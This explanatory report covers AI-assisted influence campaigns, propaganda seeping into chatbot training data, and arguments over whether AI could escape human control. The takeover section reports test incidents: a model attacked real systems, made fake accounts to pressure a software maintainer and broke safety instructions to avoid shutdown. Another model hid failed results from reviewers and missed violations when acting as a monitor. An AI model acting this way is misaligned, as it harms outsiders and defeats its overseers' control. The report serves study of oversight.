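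The scale measures how far material spread, not whether anyone believed it. A fake video that a million people watched but didn't believe could score higher than one that convinced a thousand people.

### Flooding people with content

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers nine influence operations that used Claude, the company's AI model. LKM Company, a French advertising agency, was behind one of them. It set up about 70 fake local news sites and had Claude write articles for them or rewrite real ones, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite political directions for different readers. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and more than 250 fake accounts on X commented on them. Most of the articles drew little visible reaction from real people.

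One person in Bangladesh automated nearly the whole process of making fake news videos for YouTube. One program prompted Claude for 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image descriptions at a time, and another queued the finished videos for YouTube. The operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts. He or she wanted stories that villagers with limited literacy could follow, and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". Anthropic found matching videos on several channels but no sign that they had reached a wider audience.

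OpenAI's findings are similar. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an effort to promote the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel. Of the 36 articles OpenAI checked on the institute's website, 34 came from elsewhere on the internet, and some carried the wrong author's name. The campaign used ChatGPT to write the social media posts that advertised the site, but few people saw them. Another Russian campaign used an AI newsreader. OpenAI (2025) counted about 255,000 views for that campaign's 50 YouTube videos, but found no evidence that anyone had re-shared them or that news outlets had cited them. The campaign's main X account had 172 followers.

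| Campaign | What it produced | Known audience | Category | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political posts in Kenya | Batches of 50 posts that imitated ordinary citizens | None outside its own accounts and local influencers | 1 | Anthropic |
| LKM Company, France | 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites | Little visible engagement | 2 | Anthropic |
| Election platform aimed at Malaysia | About 1,000 fake accounts and a fake news site | No evidence of a real one | 2 | Anthropic |
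| Fake news in Bangladesh | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories | Videos on several channels | 3 | Anthropic |
| International Burke Institute, Russia | Posts promoting a fake think tank | Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each | Low 3 | OpenAI |
| Radio Lengo Songo, Central African Republic | Daily scripts and posts with Russian talking points | FM listeners and readers of local news | 4 | Anthropic |
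| Fake journalists, Iran | Almost 100 articles | About a dozen small and medium outlets; few comments | 4 | Johnson |
| "Dark Clark", Russia | Fake audio clips and a front think tank | Fact-checks and official denials in Latin America | 5 | Johnson |

Even these modest figures may be too high, because fake accounts can inflate views and follower counts. For instance, the operators of the Malaysian platform had a dashboard that showed figures in the millions for one official's account. Anthropic could not verify those figures, and the platform's business was to generate artificial views.

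The ease of writing with AI has also not led every propagandist to post more. According to Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, fake Russian and Chinese accounts on X halved their posts between 2024 and 2026, while the number of accounts stayed between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country. The company concludes that the operators are probably using AI to write better posts rather than more posts.

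Flooding a platform with posts may not require a language model. Alethea's *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026) describes how Doppelgänger, a Russian state-backed operation, targeted the American midterm elections of November 2026. Over three days in October, more than 1,000 fake accounts produced an estimated 150,000 quote-posts, which embed somebody else's post in a new one. The accounts added no words of their own, so nobody had to write anything. By 10 October, X had suspended enough of the accounts to leave about 38,000 quote-posts visible, and individual posts drew little engagement from real users.

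### Campaigns that found real audiences

Anthropic found that the operations with the widest real audiences distributed their material through state media. In the Central African Republic, a Russian speaker used Claude to produce items for the radio station Radio Lengo Songo, with scripts that passed as the work of local journalists. According to the investigative project All Eyes On Wagner, the Russian mercenary force Wagner created and funded the station in 2017. Claude also drafted contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and recommended which staff to keep or dismiss. The audience came from the station, while AI let one person do the work of its editorial office and personnel department.

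The Russian campaign that OpenAI calls "Dark Clark" posed as a research platform in Latin America. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, the platform's employees apparently did not know that they were working for Russians, and its leader, "Mia Clark", did not exist. As Johnson reports, the group spread a fake recording of the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador insulting Ecuadorians. During protests in Bolivia in May, it released another fake recording, in which a supposed employee of the state water company warned that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied this.

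This is the best recent evidence against the view that AI-assisted propaganda never has any effect. A denial shows that officials took a rumour seriously, but it doesn't show how many people believed it. It is also hard to tell how much AI contributed. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign content with it. The fake recordings probably depended on AI much more than the think tank did, since the think tank relied on real employees.

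The Iranian campaign in the same report invented at least seven journalists and used their names to offer real publications articles about the war between the United States and Iran. Editors accepted dozens of the articles, which is a success for a propagandist, but readers often ignored them.

### Faking agreement

People often judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to share it. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, argue that AI could exploit this habit on a large scale. Their article in *Science* is a policy argument by 22 researchers, not an experiment. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that:

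- keep persistent identities and memories
- work towards shared goals while varying their tone and content
- adapt in real time to people's reactions and to signals from the platform
- need little human oversight
- can operate on several platforms.

Older networks of automated accounts repeat the same text on a schedule. Platforms can catch them by looking for accounts that behave too similarly for it to be a coincidence. A swarm would be harder to recognise, and its attack would go roughly as follows:

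1. The agents map who talks to whom and choose communities that may be receptive.
2. They join as ordinary members, with realistic photos, the right slang and irregular posting hours, and they stay.
3. They introduce the same claim in different communities, in words that suit each one, and like each other's posts.
4. They track which versions get a response and spread those.
5. Real members see agreement among people who appear to have nothing in common. They conclude that most people hold this view, and some of them start repeating it.

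The deception works because agreement among independent people is evidence. Suppose ten strangers each have a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and both answers seemed equally likely beforehand. If all ten independently reach the same answer, it has about a 98% chance of being right. If one person controls all ten accounts, the chance is 60% at best, and lower if that person is lying. Someone who mistakes the second case for the first will be far too confident, even though their reasoning is sound.

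*Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026) reports that hundreds of AI agents opened fake accounts by themselves on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts. The agents ran on Chinese models that anyone can download, mostly with the safeguards switched off. The article's sources were security researchers and unnamed American officials, who considered the campaigns crude.

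*Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a longer reprint of the article, adds that the Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans and attracted nearly 80,000 followers. Investigators traced two other campaigns to Israeli companies. An American official said that in one of them, thousands of accounts discussed Israel's coming election and posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) describes a smaller network from Iran that also posed as ordinary Americans, with 35 Facebook and Instagram accounts and thousands of followers.

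Such agents are still unusual. Two Six Technologies found that Russian and Chinese operators on X were not widely using them to create accounts. That finding covers only one platform and two countries, so it doesn't contradict the reports about Iran and Israel.

Other operations have used fake personas that can hold a conversation. Candid.Technology reported that in 2025 an influence-for-hire network kept a record of each persona's history and told its accounts to answer with humour or sarcasm when anyone accused them of being bots. Anthropic later found that people it linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization, an exiled Iranian opposition group, had used an AI agent to read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and imitate his style. The agent then held live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know that AI was involved.

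| Step in a swarm attack | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Personas with a lasting identity and memory | Observed | The 2025 influence-for-hire network; the shared agent in the Iranian opposition case |
| Agents that open and run accounts on several platforms | Observed, but crude | The Iranian, Chinese and Israeli campaigns of 2026 |
| Gaining the trust of real people in conversation | Observed in isolated cases | The copied activist, whose contacts already trusted him |
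| Adapting to reactions | Partly observed | Replies to accusations and dashboards that count likes; constant large-scale testing of messages is a prediction |
| Persuading a community that a false majority is real | Predicted | No measured case in these operations |
| Wider harm, such as silenced critics or acceptance of postponed elections | Predicted | Schroeder and colleagues call these claims conditional |

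The gap between the observed and predicted steps matters because earlier fake crowds had little measurable effect. Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a large operation on Twitter in 2016, but Schroeder and colleagues cite research that found 1% of users saw 70% of its content and detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They think AI can make such operations cheaper and faster. An AI-run operation would still have to reach people who did not already agree with its posts.

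The TechLetters article *We ran the first fully autonomous end-to-end information operation* describes a system that ran a whole campaign against 10,000 simulated users. Their support for eating insects and trust in Russia both rose, and in another test trust in public institutions fell. These results show that software can plan and run such a campaign without human help, but simulations cannot establish how real people would respond, because simulated users have no friends to consult and nothing else competing for their attention.

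Schroeder and colleagues also mention changes that could limit the harm. People may move to smaller private groups or rely more on established news organisations. Social media companies lose money if users leave in disgust, but fake activity also inflates the figures that attract advertisers, so the companies may remove only enough of it to keep users.

### Steering chatbots

A company can steer its chatbot's answers through its standing instructions, its training or the sources it consults.

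On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began mentioning a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions, including one about baseball. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions so that it would give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised tighter checks and began publishing the instructions.

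The incident shows that a person with the right access can push a political message through a widely used chatbot by editing a few lines of text. Users noticed because the edit was clumsy. Far fewer would have noticed if Grok had slanted its answers only when people asked about South Africa. Publishing a chatbot's instructions helps expose such edits, but it does not reveal a slant that comes from training. Such edits may have little effect on opinion, as Velez and colleagues found when they gave a chatbot hidden instructions for eight weeks.

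States can influence chatbots that they do not own, because developers train models on text from the internet. *Propaganda is Already Influencing Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found large amounts of Chinese state-media material in public training data, and showed that commercial models had memorised some of its distinctive phrases. Those models also described China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. That difference alone could reflect what Chinese speakers generally write, so the researchers gave an open model extra training on state-media texts, and its answers about China's government became more positive. This is good evidence that propaganda can bias a model's answers, whether or not anyone wrote it for that purpose.

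Schroeder and colleagues point out that the Russian "Pravda" network copies articles across hundreds of websites that are awkward to use and have few human visitors, so the articles are probably meant for the programs that collect text for AI models. The researchers call this tactic "LLM grooming", after large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

Tests of whether the tactic works have produced very different results. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the network 33% of the time. Its prompts included leading questions and requests to write false stories. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov et al., 2025) found disinformation in only 5% of answers and references to the network in 8%, mainly on subjects that better sources had written little about. On this evidence, a propagandist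 has a better chance of influencing answers about an obscure rumour than about a famous event.

Many chatbots also search the web before they answer, so a campaign can influence their answers without waiting for the next round of training. Alethea warns that Doppelgänger's fabricated articles, published on copies of real French and Israeli news sites, are already in Google's index and that chatbots, especially Grok, risk citing them. It does not count how many answers have done so. A search company can remove a fake page from its index within days, whereas a claim a model learned in training may remain until its developers retrain it.

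### Why so little of it spreads

Bengio and colleagues found little systematic evidence that manipulation with AI is widespread in the real world, or that it works better than manipulation by people. Investigations by AI companies found few signs that people shared manipulative AI content widely. Only about 1% of the content that social media users or fact-checkers flagged as misleading was classed as AI-generated.

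That 1% is evidence against claims that AI has already drowned out the truth, but it includes only content that someone both flagged and recognised as AI-generated, and a well-written post by a language model looks like any other post. It also predates the agent-run campaigns of 2026. BISI's *AI in State-Directed Influence* gives AI a larger share, putting fakes made without AI at seven times the number made with it in the 2024 American elections. That would mean one fake in eight was made with AI.

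The usual explanation is that getting posts seen is harder than producing them. Writing one takes seconds, but reaching readers requires accounts that survive a platform's checks, followers or paid advertising, and luck with the algorithm that decides what users see. Campaigns also compete for limited attention, so if they all double their output, the average post gets fewer readers.

AI agents that open and manage accounts matter more to a campaign than AI-written text. Suppose, for illustration, that a campaign spends $10,000 on writing and $40,000 on distribution. If AI makes the writing free, the same reach costs $40,000 instead of $50,000, so each dollar buys 25% more reach. If agents also halve the cost of distribution, the total falls to $20,000, and each dollar buys two and a half times as much reach as it did originally.

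The more successful operations used existing audiences. Radio Lengo Songo already had listeners, and Iran's invented journalists used other people's publications. The owner of a chatbot has the easiest access to an audience, since users come to the chatbot with their questions.

### Do successful campaigns go uncounted?

Threat reports include only campaigns that someone detected, so the known cases may be the clumsy ones. Skilled operators would avoid the mistakes of Doppelgänger, whose accounts posted in bursts timed to the second, and LKM, whose websites published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other.

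The companies also see only part of each campaign. Anthropic can watch people build a campaign with Claude, but it cannot follow the material once it is published elsewhere and has to rely on outside evidence for its effects. OpenAI learned about Dark Clark largely because the operators wrote their internal reports with ChatGPT. If they had used an open model on their own computers, OpenAI would have seen none of this. In February 2026, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* reported that a user connected with Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to edit status reports. OpenAI inferred from the reports a "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" effort to suppress dissent, most of which it presumably never saw.

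The number of known campaigns is a minimum, but the hidden ones don't necessarily have large audiences. A campaign can conceal who is behind it, but journalists, fact-checkers and rival politicians can see any content that reaches millions of people. The operation with OpenAI's highest rating drew fact-checks and official denials before OpenAI exposed it. Undetected success is more plausible when each post looks harmless and the only deception is how many people seem to be behind the posts, as in a swarm.

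An effect is also more plausible when the target audience is small. Anthropic linked one operation with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates. Its operator profiled 18 members of the European Parliament, compiled files on United Nations investigators who had criticised the country's conduct in Sudan, and wrote testimony for two supposedly independent speakers at the UN Human Rights Council. Anthropic could not confirm that the testimony or the files reached their intended audiences. If they did, reaching those few dozen people might have mattered more than getting a million views, yet the operation would have ranked low on a scale that measures public exposure.

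Even for campaigns that investigators know well, the effect on public opinion is mostly unknown. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign propaganda but treats its influence on public opinion as an open question. To answer it, researchers would need to know who saw a campaign and compare their views with the views of similar people who didn't. Social media companies have the data on who saw a campaign, and AI companies have the records of how it was made.

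## Could AI systems themselves take control?

People were behind every influence campaign that investigators have traced, including the ones that AI agents ran. The argument that AI systems could escape human control altogether has four premises:

1. AI systems will become able to overpower human institutions such as governments, armies and large companies.
2. Some of these systems will acquire aims that their makers did not intend.
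3. Those aims will give the systems reasons to gain power and avoid correction.
4. People will fail to notice this, or fail to stop it in time.

None of this requires a machine that is conscious or hates people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) stresses that each step in such an argument needs its own evidence.

In October 2025 Ken McCallum, who heads Britain's domestic security service, MI5, named autonomous AI that may evade human control as a potential future risk. He added that he was "not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios", according to the House of Lords Library.

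### How capable are the systems?

Overpowering an institution would take long, planned work, so researchers track the length of the tasks that AI can complete alone. The United Nations panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that AI could complete doubled every four to seven months. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reports estimates from the UK's AI Security Institute that the length for cybersecurity tasks was at first doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months, and the strongest models released since then are improving even faster. Doubling every eight months nearly triples the length in a year, and doubling every five months increases it more than fivefold.

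AI also does a growing share of the work of building AI. According to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026), AI led 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. In September, OpenAI valued its research agents' usage at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. If AI did all of this work, each generation of systems could build the next without people, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Systems might then become able to overpower institutions before anyone had studied the generations in between.

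That last step is a forecast. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* notes that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and that progress could slow down as well as speed up. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) calls recursive self-improvement speculative and asks what the "self" is.

The best reason to doubt the first premise for now is that current models seem too weak. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Three researchers at the evaluator METR examined that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that the risk from the company's July models was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were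 limited, and less because of the safeguards or alignment training. This reason will no longer hold if the models keep improving.

The reviewers also found that Anthropic's report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they were not sure the company's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light, since it relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove passages from it, but did neither.

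A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered the risks of using AI to automate AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to the radio station Gaydio, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, also called the present risk low but worried about superintelligence arising from AI that builds smarter versions of itself.

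### Do they acquire aims that nobody intended?

Developers reward a model for certain behaviour and hope that it learns the aim behind the reward. It may instead learn something else that earned the same reward during training. The United Nations panel found "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions", and added that such cases were accumulating. It also found a lack of reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems.

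This finding is narrower than a prediction that people will lose control. Nobody can guarantee that a human employee will follow instructions either. The risk depends on how often agents disobey, how much damage that can do, and whether anyone can stop them.

A test by the AI Security Institute in July 2026 produced one of the most serious known cases. The institute asked several models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. To see what the models could do at their most dangerous, it gave them access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters. According to the institute's *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

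Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for most of these cases. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), they occurred in nine of its 43 runs, which leaves one case among the other 79 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted, but calls the incident serious.

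In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in a simulation to test whether the model's behaviour could be excused by a belief that everyone it dealt with was simulated. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The AI Security Institute found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make attacks less frequent. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

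Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario. They also said more often that they were being tested, so it's hard to tell whether they have become safer or are better at recognising tests.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. These cases are easier to excuse because the models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had in fact connected them to the internet. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

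In all these tests, the models were working on a task that people had set. Mythos 5 went far beyond the limits of the exercise while trying to solve the institute's puzzle. This is a failure of alignment, because the testers also wanted it to respect those limits. But a system that pursued a goal of its own, unrelated to its task, would be stronger evidence for the second premise.

The premise also matters less if unintended aims can be harmless. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building superhuman AI would lead to human extinction. Carlsmith (2025) replies to one of the book's central arguments in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, arguing that AI with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. If so, a developer would only have to make a system reliable in situations where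 it could do great damage, rather than give it perfect values.

That is an easier goal, but the July test shows that developers may not know in advance which situations those are. A routine puzzle became dangerous because the connection reached real people.

### Would such aims lead a system to seek power?

Suppose a company has an AI agent whose only job is to keep its computer network running. The agent cannot do this job if somebody switches it off, and it is more likely to succeed if it has more passwords and computers. It therefore has a reason to avoid being switched off and to gain more access, although neither is its aim. The same reasoning applies to many other aims, so the third premise does not require an AI that wants power for its own sake.

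There is some experimental evidence for this. The United Nations panel reports that AI systems in laboratory settings have violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Mythos 5's fake accounts are a small example from outside the laboratory, because the model tried to gain influence over a stranger to solve a puzzle.

Sienicki and Sienicki answer that not every capable AI must seek power or resist intervention, since this depends on the system and its constraints. A simple model makes the point clearer. Let *q* be the chance that a system achieves its aim while staying within its limits, and *p* the chance that an attempt to seize more power would succeed. Assume that success guarantees the aim, while failure leads people to shut the system down. If the system cares only about its aim, seizing power pays only when

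p > q

An AI system with a 95% chance of finishing an ordinary task without taking control would have reason to try taking control only if it were more than 95% sure of succeeding. If its aim were something people would never allow, its chance of achieving that aim without taking control might be 1%, and a 2% chance of taking control successfully would be reason enough to try. The greatest danger therefore comes from systems whose aims conflict so badly with people's wishes that they have little to lose by trying.

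Real models don't weigh risks and gains so precisely. Mythos 5 attacked a real project for the sake of a test, though there was little to gain, so poor judgement can also lead a system to overstep its limits. But a system that oversteps when it is unlikely to succeed is easier to catch than one that waits for a good chance.

The risk also depends heavily on the jobs that people give AI agents. An agent that has to find one file by the evening would gain little from controlling a government, but one with an open-ended instruction to increase a company's profits for years could always use more money and influence. As agents become able to work alone for longer, companies have more reason to give them open-ended jobs.

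### Would people notice in time?

The AI Security Institute discovered the July incident when its security team saw unusual data leaving its systems, and contained it within about an hour of discovery. One of the four earlier break-ins happened in January 2026, but Anthropic identified it only in August. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed it.

Nobody can read hundreds of millions of AI transcripts, so developers use AI to review them. Faisal reports that when the institute evaluated OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the model hid failed results from reviewers. When the model acted as a reviewer, it missed known safety violations in 19% of transcripts. That rose to 51% when it was also given the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts.

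More information made the reviewer worse, possibly because the reasoning contained excuses that the reviewer accepted. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications like those of Mythos 5 could make monitoring harder.

The main weakness of the fourth premise is that a takeover would probably need many steps, which gives people many chances to catch it. If an attempt had five steps and a reviewer had a 19% chance of missing each one, independently of the others, all five would go unnoticed in about one in 4,000 attempts. With a 51% chance, it would be about one in 29. Failed attempts would warn everybody long before one succeeded.

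However, the errors may not be independent. A reviewer that accepts a bad excuse at the first step may also accept it at the next four, and then the chance of missing the whole attempt stays close to 19%. Developers can reduce this risk by using reviewers that differ from each other and from the model they are checking, and by keeping people involved in the most important decisions.

Pre-release tests are also becoming less informative. In 85% of runs in the institute's evaluation, Astra suspected that it was being tested. A model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave differently when it does not.

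Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says the company's models are very unlikely to have a severe, pervasive misalignment that it has not discovered. If they did, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, partly because of examples that the company had left out of the public version.

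Outsiders depend on the companies for much of what they know. Salvaggio points out that Anthropic removed the evidence METR had found most useful for estimating how much AI speeds up the company's research, on the grounds that it might help competitors. Gaydio cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the AI Security Institute for testing before release. Companies can have good commercial reasons for such decisions, but the decisions leave fewer people able to notice a problem.

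### The letter to the prime minister

On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute's two directors, De Zoete and Burnikell, told the British prime minister that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, with potentially significant harm (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). They prefaced this with "we believe, though remain highly uncertain", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

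They reasoned that AI companies increasingly use AI to develop their next models. This could speed up progress and leave less time to assess the risks, while the work passes to systems that people find harder to monitor. The directors wrote that recursive self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". They knew of no way to ensure that a model consistently acts as its developers intend, and no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

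The conclusion compares two speeds, and Sienicki and Sienicki express the same idea as a gap:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Here C_AI is what AI systems can do at time *t*, and C_control is the combined ability of developers, governments and institutions to understand, monitor and interrupt them. The gap widens whenever C_AI grows faster than C_control. Knowing whether the gap is widening or stable is not enough to tell whether control is adequate to keep people safe. For example, control could remain adequate as the gap widens if the safeguards had a large margin to begin with. There is no agreed way to measure C_AI or C_control.

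The letter is therefore best read as an expert warning about the fourth premise. It gives good reasons to expect oversight to become harder, but a lack of evidence that safety techniques will work doesn't show that they will fail. Whether future systems would seek power is a separate question.

Burnham published the letter the next day and called for an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", to keep humans in control, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He also pointed to a recent cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions ministry that AI had probably assisted. Woollacott reports that the country's cybersecurity centre learned of more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. These attacks are a reason to improve cyber defences, but attackers using AI are a different problem from AI acting against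 everyone's wishes.

### Capability is not power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known sceptical case in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They see AI as a tool that people can keep under control, comparable to electricity or the internet. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world around it. A model may do very well in tests and still have no money, legal authority or access to anything important. Its power depends largely on what people let it do.

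Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to be slow to give AI such power, because organisations, laws and habits take a long time to change, and people in fields where mistakes are dangerous demand proof of reliability. A system that badly misunderstood its instructions would fail at small tasks long before anyone trusted it with large ones. People can also control a system without aligning it perfectly, for example by limiting its permissions, monitoring it and building in ways to stop it.

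Dhar and Sedoc (2026) reach a similar practical conclusion in *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*. They think hard guarantees from the technology itself are practically impossible, and they want governments and companies to set limits on its use.

Progress in AI agents since the essay appeared has weakened parts of this case. Adoption has been fast inside AI companies, rising at Anthropic from under 1% to 26% in six months. These companies are unusually quick to adopt AI, and an army or a court may take far longer. But a loss of control would also be most likely to begin at these companies, because they have the strongest models and use them to build the next ones.

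The incidents partly support the claim that power depends on permission. Mythos 5 could not have attacked anyone if the institute had kept it off the internet. But in the four earlier break-ins, nobody had meant to give the models internet access, and Mythos 5 used an ordinary internet connection to try to gain influence over a software project that no one had authorised it to touch. A capable system can sometimes use the limited access it has to gain more, so capability and power are less separate than the essay suggests.

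Its argument about trust has a similar weakness. Reliable work on small tasks is a good reason to trust a system with larger ones only if the system behaves the same way when the stakes are higher. This is harder to establish when the system can often distinguish tests from ordinary use. Ordinary use provides better evidence than tests, but it rarely gives the system a chance to gain much power.

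Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. AI has since beaten elite debaters at changing opinions and professional canvassers at raising donations. Neither result shows the prediction was wrong, because people can change their minds about a policy without acting against their interests, and the donations were tiny.

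The best-supported advice is to limit what AI systems can access. Doing so would have prevented all the break-ins that Anthropic and the institute described, whatever the models' aims were. But these limits will sacrifice more as agents become more useful, because most of that usefulness comes from access to email, code, money and other people's systems.

### How far is a failed test from a takeover?

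Several incidents resemble parts of a takeover, but on a very small scale.

| A takeover would require | What has happened so far | What nobody has observed |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into important systems | Models entered real outside systems during tests | A model holding such systems against determined defenders |
| Power over people | A model used fake accounts to pressure one software maintainer | Officials or soldiers obeying an AI system against their government |
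| Secrecy | One break-in went unidentified for about seven months | A large operation staying hidden while people searched for it |
| Resistance to shutdown | Models broke safety instructions in laboratory settings | A model surviving a serious effort to remove it from the real world |
| A lasting aim of its own | Models broke limits while working on tasks that people had set | Many copies pursuing the same unintended aim for months |

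Different models did these things in separate tests, often with safeguards switched off. No known system has combined them. Controlling a country would also require electricity, chips, repairs and physical force, most of which still depend on people. The incidents are therefore evidence that developers cannot yet make models reliably obey limits, but much weaker evidence that a model could defeat a state.

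How close AI systems are to being able to take control also depends on how societies use them. A system would need extraordinary abilities to defeat an army from outside, but far less ability if it already ran the army's communications, supplies and weapons. People could give it that role through a series of reasonable decisions, even if no system had tried to gain it.

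## Could people lose control gradually, without anyone seizing it?

A ruler's need for other people makes coups difficult. Kulveit and colleagues argued in January 2025 that governments' and companies' need for people also protects the public in ordinary times, perhaps even more than votes do. If governments and companies could rely on AI instead, people could lose their influence even if nobody plotted against them and every AI system did what its owner asked.

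People influence society deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also influence it without meaning to. For example, shops stock what customers can pay for, and a government that needs engineers builds schools. This unintended influence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it. Kulveit and colleagues predict that it will shrink in the economy, in culture and in the state.

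### The economy

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. People are therefore both the main customers and the main earners. A coffee drinker gets her coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want her money, and she has money mostly because somebody pays for her work.

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved to others. If AI did nearly all mental work better and more cheaply, they would have few tasks left to move to. Kulveit and colleagues expect even reluctant firms to switch to AI, because their competitors will. A firm can copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing power, while a new employee needs years of training. Employers also pay taxes on wages and must follow safety and minimum-wage rules, which hardly apply to AI. Once people expect a job to disappear,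 fewer of them train for it, which gives employers another reason to automate.

Wages may give little warning, because in a simplified model in the paper they rise at first and then collapse before AI has taken over every task.

People could grow richer while their influence declined. Suppose their spending doubles from 70 to 140 while the whole economy grows from 100 to 1,000. They can buy twice as much, but their share of demand has fallen from 70% to 14%, so most companies earn more by serving AI firms. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI firms outbid people for land and energy until some people cannot afford necessities. Both are forecasts, and the workers' share of income had not begun to collapse when their paper came out.

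### Culture

Until now, ideas have needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear when their communities failed. AI systems can write and recommend texts, and they increasingly respond to texts by other AI systems, so a harmful idea might survive without human followers. People learned to recognise spam slowly, and a harmful idea spread by AI might develop too fast for them to learn to recognise it.

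Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes turned into a moody and occasionally hostile character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the texts ended up in the training data of later models. Some of those models, including one from Meta, would slip into the same character after a few lines of prompting. But people did most of the spreading, because they found Sydney entertaining. The case shows that one AI system can pick up a pattern from another, but not that AI systems can sustain a culture without a human audience.

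### The state

States that needed taxes and soldiers had to offer people something in return. Drawing on the historian Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues argue that the need for skilled workers and motivated troops encouraged governments to build schools and extend political rights. They think this need helped citizens even under autocrats, and was a substantial reason why South Korea and Taiwan became democracies.

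AI could do the work of officials and soldiers, as in the coup scenarios. It could also draft and interpret laws, until citizens needed AI to find out what the law required.

### A state that lives on AI-run firms

Imagine a democracy that gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on people's wages and spending and 10% from AI-run firms. Thirty years later the two figures have changed places. (The numbers are illustrative.)

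| Event | Revenue lost today | Revenue lost in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| A long strike cuts what people pay by a tenth | 8% | 1% |
| AI-run firms move a tenth of their taxable profits abroad | 1% | 8% |

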